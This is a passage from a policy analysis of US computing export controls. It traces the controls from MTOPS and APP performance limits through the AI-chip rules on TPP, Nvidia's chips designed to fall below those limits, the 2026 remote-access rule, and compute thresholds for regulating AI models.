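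None of them would have dealt with clusters. GAO also recorded the option of rating a computer by its attainable performance, but this would not have dealt with clusters either, because it would have covered processors that could be added to a machine's empty slots but not other machines that could be connected to it by cable.

### How officials justified the limits

Goodman and colleagues (1995) proposed a method for choosing the performance limit. Their method remains a useful model because they identified three premises that must hold for any limit to make sense: some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that allow governments to control them.

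From the third premise they derived a lower bound, the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could get regardless of controls. This was either the best machine the country could build itself or the best Western machine that had become "uncontrollable". They judged controllability by factors such as a machine's size, how many were sold, whether the maker sold through resellers and how easily a buyer could upgrade the machine. They also allowed up to two years after launch for a market to mature. In mid-1995 the bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

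The upper bound came from the first premise. Goodman and colleagues asked people who worked on military problems for the smallest computer that could do the job, then looked up its CTP. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed, since a code-breaker who needs a key within 24 hours may have no use for it after 48. The computing power a given problem requires also tends to fall over the years, because people find more efficient ways to solve it. Goodman and colleagues found one group of applications, in research and development, starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000.

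A limit between the two bounds, about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, would be enforceable and would still protect something. But on the study's own projections, uncontrollable machines would exceed the performance needed for the first group of applications within about two years and for the second before 2000, so the method could justify a limit only temporarily.

Goodman and colleagues also offered three ways to choose a limit within the range. A cautious government would control everything it could by setting the limit at the lower bound. A second option was to set the limit just below the least demanding application that the government could still protect. A government that also cared about sales would look for a level with many customers just below it and many military applications just above. The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in 1996 fits the second approach. The 2,000 limit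 for military buyers fits none of the three, since it was well below what the study considered controllable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticised the study. It found no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For example, the study suggested that a model became hard to track once its maker had sold between 200 and several thousand units, a very wide range. It also said that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, without estimating that cost. GAO's own enquiries suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls.

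"Uncontrollable" was therefore partly a judgement about how much effort governments and companies were willing to make. Goodman and colleagues, who had only about three months for the whole study, acknowledged that it was partly subjective. The larger gap concerned the second premise, because the study examined American uses of fast computers. The government had not systematically gathered information on what other countries could do with them.

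The 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. Computers had many military uses, but it had become difficult to find any that were extremely important, that countries of concern were likely to pursue effectively, and that controls set at a controllable level of computing would seriously hold back.

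The law required the President to report to Congress before the limit for Tier 3 could rise to 28,000 MTOPS. His August 2000 report relied on that study. The study had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found only 22 applications in the President's report. Of the 172, 47 ran on computers of between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change opened to civilian buyers in Tier 3. The President's report did not assess how releasing any particular application would affect national security.

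The Defense Department replied that military uses of fast computers were "almost ubiquitous", and that the report had only needed to give examples. This was a reasonable description but a poor defence of the limit, because if nearly every level of computing helps with some military task, military need no longer favours one number over another. That left availability as the basis for the limit, and in practice officials set the limit just above the next mass-market machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

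### The change to adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to replace CTP, and the United States adopted the new measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP treated cheap systems made from off-the-shelf processors as equivalent to specialised supercomputers of much greater military value.

One cause was the credit CTP gave for short operations. Makers of ordinary processors had added circuits for sound and video that worked on many short numbers at once. Under the word-length formula, a chip that could do either two 64-bit operations or eight 16-bit operations in one cycle would earn 2 for the 64-bit operations and 4 for the 16-bit ones, though most scientific simulations need the longer operations. The bureau found that counting short operations overstated the scientific power of these systems by up to a factor of two.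 CTP had also become so complicated that calculating it could require a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even with those details experts sometimes disagreed about the result.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, known as double precision. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

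R is a processor's peak rate in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

A vector processor can apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, such as updating the temperature at 64 points in a weather model. On suitable problems, it spends more of its time calculating and comes closer to its theoretical peak. Suppose two machines each peak at 1 teraflop in double precision. The vector machine is rated at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 WT and the other at 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 WT, so only the vector machine exceeds the limit. A vector machine reached the limit at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops, and any other machine at 2.5 teraflops.

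CTP's designers wanted a measure that would apply to all kinds of hardware, with little regard to architecture. The designers of its replacement found that they could not predict performance without considering the type of machine, so they gave vector processors a higher weight than others. This meant defining a vector processor, and their definition requires at least two vector functional units and at least eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers) of at least 64 elements each. A processor with 32-element registers would get the lower weight, however fast it was.

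The APP control covers a computer of any design if it is fast enough, unlike the control on convolutional networks for satellite images, which applies to only one design. The weights are a crude correction, however. The bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation and acknowledged that existing machines varied widely in efficiency. Two non-vector machines with the same peak performance had the same rating, even if one did twice as much useful work.

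APP did not solve the problem of clusters either. The bureau's guide gives the example of a cluster of servers, each with four AMD Opteron processors running at 2.6 GHz and completing two operations per cycle. Each processor contributes 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT, so each server is rated at 0.00624 WT. If ordinary Ethernet connects the servers, the whole cluster has the rating of its fastest server, however many there are. The guide also covers the Cray XT3, which connects Opterons of the same speed through Cray's own network. For that machine, the exporter must add up all the processors, and 1,024 of them total about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. An Ethernet cluster of 256 servers has the same number of processors and the same theoretical peak, but its rating is 256 times lower.

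Part of that difference reflects performance, because the Cray's processors can exchange data much faster, but that does not make the machine 256 times as useful. The rule makes more sense if officials were, in effect, choosing a measure that gave the highest scores to machines they could still control. Anyone could buy servers and Ethernet cables, whereas few companies made machines like the XT3. The bureau itself wrote that the 0.75 WT limit took account of the Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and that the assessment behind APP had looked for a class of machines that was both important and controllable.

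By then there were few such machines. The bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by six, or about 90 per cent, over the next six months.

AMD still publishes APP values for its server processors (AMD, 2026), although the Wassenaar states agreed as early as December 2009 to raise the limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. APP suits scientific simulation for weapons and similar work, as its designers intended, but it can fail completely for other purposes. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, and developers now train most large AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that does only that kind of arithmetic could therefore be extremely valuable for AI and still have an APP of zero. Its CTP would have been above zero, since CTP counted the short operations that officials later removed because they distorted the ranking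 of supercomputers.

### Whether such controls can hold

Some critics think the problem went beyond the CTP formula. Lewis, in *H200*, an essay against recent controls on AI chips, argues that the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine weaker chips and because officials constantly had to update the figures to match what was available abroad. He adds that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, now the third largest by production. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no parameter adequately measured a computer system's performance and that the controls should end. President Clinton said in January of that year that he also favoured ending them, because there was no meaningful standard, but a 1998 law obliged him to keep them.

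Lewis is right about clusters and updates. His point about China is harder to establish, because a country with a large electronics industry had commercial reasons to make chips anyway. The two arguments also partly conflict. If Chinese buyers could easily get round the limits, the limits gave them little reason to develop substitutes, though fear of stricter controls might have done so.

The argument for the controls, that they bought time, is strongest for the Cold War, when supercomputers were large, few and dependent on the maker's engineers. Goodman and colleagues (1995) found few examples of hostile countries secretly acquiring and using Western machines in that period. Johnston cites a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers had yet to match Intel's 386 processor, by then standard in American desktop computers. Central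 planning probably explains some of that gap, so export controls can't be credited with all of it.

The controls were less effective in the 1990s, but they were not useless. After the 1996 changes, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers without a licence. The IBM subsidiary responsible pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO asked for evidence that countries of concern had broken the rules by boosting imported machines beyond the limits, and the agencies provided none. A buyer who built a cluster instead had to find the staff to run it. Goodman and colleagues counted such difficulties as a benefit in themselves, since a rival who gets the same computing power later, at greater expense and with less certainty is still at a disadvantage.

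Lewis concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not by enough to make up for the damage to American industry. The disagreement is therefore about degree, and the available figures resolve only part of it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that applications to export computer equipment, software and technology to China were worth $35 million in the 2004 financial year, compared with $780 million of actual exports of computers and components. The direct burden was small by then, but the limit had already risen to 190,000 MTOPS, and the figures exclude customers who had gone elsewhere to avoid the paperwork.

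The value of a delay also depends on which country is delayed. In June 1998 the US Department of Energy concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions, because simulations depend on data from past tests. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test experience. A new nuclear state could design simple weapons on personal computers, so no limit would have slowed it much. The department thought India and Pakistan, which had just carried out tests, might now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Little more than two years later, a single mass-market processor covered most of that range.

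## Products designed to fall below the limit: AI chip controls since 2022

Because adjusted peak performance ignores 16-bit arithmetic, US officials needed another measure when they decided in 2022 to keep the best AI chips from China. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to the control list, using a measure it now calls total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just outside the entry. The bureau rewrote the entry a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip that fell outside the new version. Since 2025 officials have relied less on a chip's specifications and more on who uses it, how much computing they get and what they do with it.

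### The 2022 limits and the A800

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The limit was 4,800. A chip does not get a higher score under this formula by working on shorter numbers, as it could under the old CTP formula, which favoured short operations. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992.

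As a second condition, the 2022 entry covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and slow connections leave the chips idle.

The A100's connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor. The version for China, the H800, had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but an exporter could sell it without a licence because its connections were too slow to fall under the entry.

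Slower connections were a modest disadvantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, to manage communication. Moonshot AI also used H800s to train Kimi K2.

The entry was weak partly because it covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits. A designer could avoid control by keeping a chip below either one, and would naturally choose the limit that mattered less to customers.

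### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition. The 43 comments it had received on the chip controls included a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation, replacing four formulas with two paragraphs.

A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged buyers to link many smaller chips, as the builders of clusters had done under the MTOPS limits. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) For chips meant for data centres, the new entry had two levels:

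- The stricter level covered a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for China.
- The milder level covered a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could notify the government and wait for an answer instead of applying for a licence.

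The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20's total processing performance is 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The chip therefore fell outside both levels of control.

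The table compares the chips, using Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions with the fastest connections. Bandwidth is in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Bandwidth between chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
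| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 is an H100 design with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The disabled silicon still counts towards the area, which lowers the chip's performance density. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the controls would have applied. Nvidia therefore had to use a large, expensive piece of silicon and leave much of it idle, which raised the price of each unit of computing and made large clusters of weak chips less attractive.

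### Why the H20 was good at running models

With the interconnect condition gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full connection speed. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100 had. Neither affected TPP or density.

In training, a chip processes many tokens at once and uses each number it fetches from memory many times, so its arithmetic speed usually matters most. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need nearly seven times as many H20s to do the same arithmetic in the same time. The bureau's 2023 explanation of the controls referred to advanced models "trained on" these chips, and TPP is a sensible measure of a chip's usefulness for training.

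The speed of running a finished model can depend more on how fast the chip reads memory than on how fast it calculates. Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 32 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 125 tokens per second. The H100 can produce about 105, which makes the less controlled H20 about a fifth faster. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 64 billion in total, so at 125 tokens per second the H20 performs 8 trillion operations per second. This is less than 3 per cent of the 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second it is capable of.

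The H20's advantage shrinks when the company serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for a whole batch of users. Above about 37 users at a time (296 ÷ 8), the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, whereas the H100 does not reach that point until nearly 300. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip has to reread stored data about each one.

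The distinction between training models and running them has also become less clear. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which requires a model to generate enormous numbers of trial answers. A chip that runs models well also helps with that part of training.

### Ordinary processors above the limit

The 2023 entry also covered some products that officials were less worried about. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285. The 2022 entry did not cover it because it lacked fast connections to other chips. The 2023 entry dropped that condition, so the card exceeded the limit. The new entry exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

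General-purpose server processors can also reach the limit. Intel has added circuits for matrix arithmetic to its server chips, and each core can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. A chip with 128 such cores running at 2.5 gigahertz would perform about 655 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,240. Companies buy processors like this to run databases and websites. The formula has some basis for counting the matrix circuits, since they make the chip more useful for AI, but a customer who never uses them still needs a licence.

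A limit on arithmetic speed will cover more ordinary products over time, as the MTOPS limits did. Exempting products by their intended market reduces this problem, but regulators must then judge what a product is for, which a numerical limit was supposed to avoid.

### The decisions on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The H20's TPP was 2,368 throughout, so no one could tell from the published limit any longer whether Nvidia could sell it.

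In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences covering some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

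The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. As with the MTOPS limits, officials seem to have started with particular products and set the limits just above their specifications. Nvidia's later B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000.

A chip still needs a licence for China above 4,800, and the bureau goes back to presuming refusal at 21,000. The rule also deals with two earlier weaknesses. It covers memory bandwidth, whose omission the H20 had exploited, and a chip loses the favourable treatment if it reaches either limit. Under the 2022 entry, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of that entry's limits.

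Besides the numerical limits, the conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026) require an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that goes to customers for use in the United States. Read literally, this cap rules out a chip made only for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, because with no US shipments the permitted amount would be zero. No earlier version of the controls had so directly removed the incentive to design such chips.

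### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that export rules did not cover cloud computing services. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that companies such as Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in South-East Asia, then sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a US agency was studying these rentals in August 2026, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

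A stricter limit on TPP would not have solved this problem, because the chips were already above the limit and were going to countries where exporters could lawfully send them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, instead regulates how the chips are used. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that AI chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

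#### What counts as significant

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. In H200s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so a similar cluster would be 2.7 times the limit. A customer limited to 758 of these chips could have done the same training in about five months, so the limit would not prevent a company willing to wait that long from training a model on the scale of V3, which came out in 2024. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 30 times as long, or more than twelve years, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training at that scale.

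TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A company that rents 700 H200s for a year gets twelve times as much computing as one that rents them for a month, but neither reaches the limit. This also makes the figure easy to check, because an operator can count its chips before it signs a contract and doesn't have to monitor every calculation.

It may be harder to decide which chips to add together. The rule's opening summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", whereas its description of the new control refers to "an entity". The difference could matter if ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 2 million TPP in one building, because their combined use would exceed the limit but no single company would come close. Morrison Foerster identifies the aggregation method as a key issue for public comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing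 they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator could also design a contract to fall below the limit by offering a customer 750 H200s at each of several unlinked sites.

#### Who the customer is and what it does

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because the bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. This seems fair, and it spares a large legitimate business. The exemption depends entirely on how the chips are used, however, and a social media company might use the same thousand chips to rank videos by day and train a language model at night. Inspecting the chips would not reveal the training, and inspecting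 the software's architecture might not either, because some recent recommender systems use the same kind of neural network as language models. To tell whether the exemption applies, the data centre therefore has to know what its customer is running, or at least be able to find out.

The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to obtain a licence if the centre begins providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after receiving its chips. It gave data centres that were already doing so 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, and that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

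A separate part of the rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Two data centres in Malaysia could therefore install identical chips under different rules.

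The rule is meant to restrict the training and running of advanced AI models, but nobody has to test a model to apply it. Chip specifications still matter, because the new control covers only chips and computers already listed in entries such as 3A090. A data centre could apparently use any number of chips below those limits without triggering the control, whatever their combined computing power.

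Where a customer is headquartered and how it uses the chips relate more directly to the government's concerns than TPP does, but they are easier to misrepresent. A customer can set up a company in another country or lie about its workload, but it cannot easily misstate the speed of a well-known chip. The bureau expects exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, so much of the work of applying the new definition falls to them.

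The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau normally drafts such rules itself, and worked with its technical advisers on the 2023 limits. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the aggregation method could still change.

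### Lawful design and smuggling

Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 around the limits, but it published their specifications and sold them openly. A numerical limit sets what a company may sell, so on one view the rule is working as intended when a company sells a chip that falls below it, because the buyer gets a weaker chip and the American company keeps some of its revenue.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, took the opposite view in December 2023, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. However, the H20 did not require a licence until April 2025. Her approach protects the purpose of a rule better than a fixed number does, but companies have less reason to rely on the published limit if they can lose billions on a product that complies with it.

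Which view is more convincing depends on how much of the dangerous capability the permitted product retains. The H800 kept all of the H100's TPP and lost only connection speed, and DeepSeek's engineers showed that they could work around that loss. It is hard to call this the intended result. The H20 comes much closer to that result for training, since it kept only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it could outperform the H100 at running models.

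Renting chips abroad was also mostly lawful before November 2026, at least under the bureau's own earlier interpretation. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The new control applies to exports and later transfers, and a chip that stays in an American data centre may undergo neither.

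Smuggling, by contrast, breaks a rule that already covers the product. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. They cite trade statistics in which the value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap could be innocent, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers associated with the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. However, prices rose sharply in 2026, when the government had begun to consider licences for the H200, so some expensive shipments may have been legal. The 1.5 gigawatt estimate also relies partly on private data.

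Redefining the controlled chip would do little to stop smuggling, because most smuggled chips are already far above the limits. Inspections, customer checks and penalties are more relevant. A definition can help when someone lies about the chip itself. A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know their TPP, and the customer has a reason to understate it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out "objective, bright-line rules" for such factories. They must presume that an advanced logic chip exceeds the limits unless they have specified grounds for thinking otherwise. One such ground is that a trusted packaging company has confirmed that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). Transistor count is a cruder guide to performance than TPP,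 but a packaging company can check it without relying on the designer's word. The November 2026 rule narrowed the grounds available to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

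## Setting a compute trigger for AI models

The November 2026 limit on rented chips applies to computing speed, so a customer who stays below it can compute for as long as it likes. A compute trigger for AI models instead counts total computation, so a developer who trains on half as many chips for twice as long gets the same figure. The total is a more natural measure of a finished model, but somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate can depend a good deal on what they include.

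### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per training token. For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations.

DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

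6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a third of the European limit of 10²⁵ and about 3 per cent of the American limit of 10²⁶.

Kimi K3 is harder to classify because the result depends on how many training tokens Moonshot AI used. If it used as many as for K2, the estimated compute is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European limit. If it used twice as many, the estimate is 1.9 × 10²⁵, well over that limit. An official who mistakenly multiplied by all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters would get 2.6 × 10²⁶ and place the model above both limits.

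The other method starts from the hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips could have done no more than

2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Its chips could have done at most about 9.5 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in the hours they ran. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, and the two estimates agree if V3's chips averaged about 35 per cent of their peak, which is an ordinary figure. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast, and this raises the ceiling to about 1.9 × 10²⁵. The laws count an 8-bit operation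 the same as a 16-bit one, unlike total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip controls. Someone who knew only the number of chips and hours could therefore not rule out that V3 had passed the European limit of 10²⁵.

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the choice of method matters little because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months' growth. This is a good answer if the aim is to distinguish the leading models from ordinary ones, but it won't help a developer whose model is as close to the threshold as K3.

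### The case for counting operations

A developer has to reserve and budget for chips months in advance, so it knows early roughly how much compute a training run will use. A regulator that wants the developer to secure its model's weights during training, or to plan its safety tests, needs a trigger that works this early.

Compute is also easy to check. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning anything about the model's design. A developer that runs its own data centre can keep worse records, but it cannot easily hide that it ran 50,000 chips for three months.

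The most interesting argument for a compute trigger is that evading it would still serve much of the law's purpose. Nvidia got round the 2022 chip controls by slowing the connections between chips, a feature that its customers could partly do without. A developer who wants to stay below a compute limit, by contrast, has to use less compute, which makes the model worse if the design and training method stay the same. However, developers change both all the time, which weakens the argument.

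Compute also tracks cost. The Institute for Law and AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this as an advantage, because a limit can cover the most advanced models without burdening universities and small firms, which cannot afford such large runs. If the limit stays fixed, this advantage shrinks each year as better chips make runs of that size cheaper.

### Compute, capability and risk

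Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that limits based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the limits are for, but they accept her premise, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

The first link in this chain is strong if capability means predicting text. A model's loss measures its errors at that task, and researchers have found that loss falls with scale in a regular way. In a well-known fit that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of about

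L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

No amount of training removes the error of 1.69. The rest of the error shrinks by about 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, if the developer divides that compute sensibly between parameters and tokens.

Laws are concerned with useful skills rather than loss, and these skills improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, since a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit. That is probably right in many cases, but an attack on a network is all-or-nothing too. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability. It completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time at 90 per cent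 per step, about 19 per cent at 95 per cent, and more than half the time at 98 per cent. Steady progress on the steps would look like a sudden jump in the model's ability to complete the attack, and a drafter choosing a compute limit cannot know in advance where that jump will come.

The second link, from capability to risk, depends on factors outside the model, such as who can use it and how well potential targets defend themselves.

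For these reasons, the law institute treats a compute limit as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, as do Heim and Koessler. In their scheme, the developer of a model above the limit must notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine what safeguards the developer needs. This seems the best use for a crude measure. Using the limit this way affects where it should be set, because testing can correct the mistake of catching a harmless model, at some expense, but a dangerous model that the filter misses goes untested, at least under this law.

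### How many models each limit covers

The Biden administration set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for that figure. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models, projects that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a few in 2025 to roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

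Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the European limit, in a count that seems to date from mid-2025. When a developer has not released the number of parameters or chips, Epoch estimates compute partly from benchmark scores, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks about how closely scores follow compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.

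A limit can cover many models without being over-inclusive. If 200 models could each help someone attack a power grid, a law that covered all 200 would be working as intended. Better evidence of over-inclusiveness is that the limits cover models that are no longer remarkable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was a leading model when it was released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European limit. A developer who repeated the same run today would get a model far behind the best, but would still have to rebut the presumption that it posed a systemic risk.

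### Strong models below the limit

Five months after Llama 3.1, DeepSeek released V3, which used less than a tenth of the training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and V3 scored 90.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems where Llama scored 73.8. The European limit therefore covered Llama but missed V3, the stronger model. DeepSeek chose the tests, which makes the comparison a little generous to V3, but the gap in compute is too large for that choice to explain V3's results.

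The current example is K3, which completed the simulated network attack but almost certainly falls below the American compute threshold, so no American state treats it as a frontier model.

Better training methods are the main reason for this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that improved algorithms do as much for a model every nine months as doubling its compute. That works out at a factor of 2.5 a year. Between the executive order in October 2023 and December 2026 there were 38 months, so the factor over the whole period is

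2^(38/9) ≈ 19.

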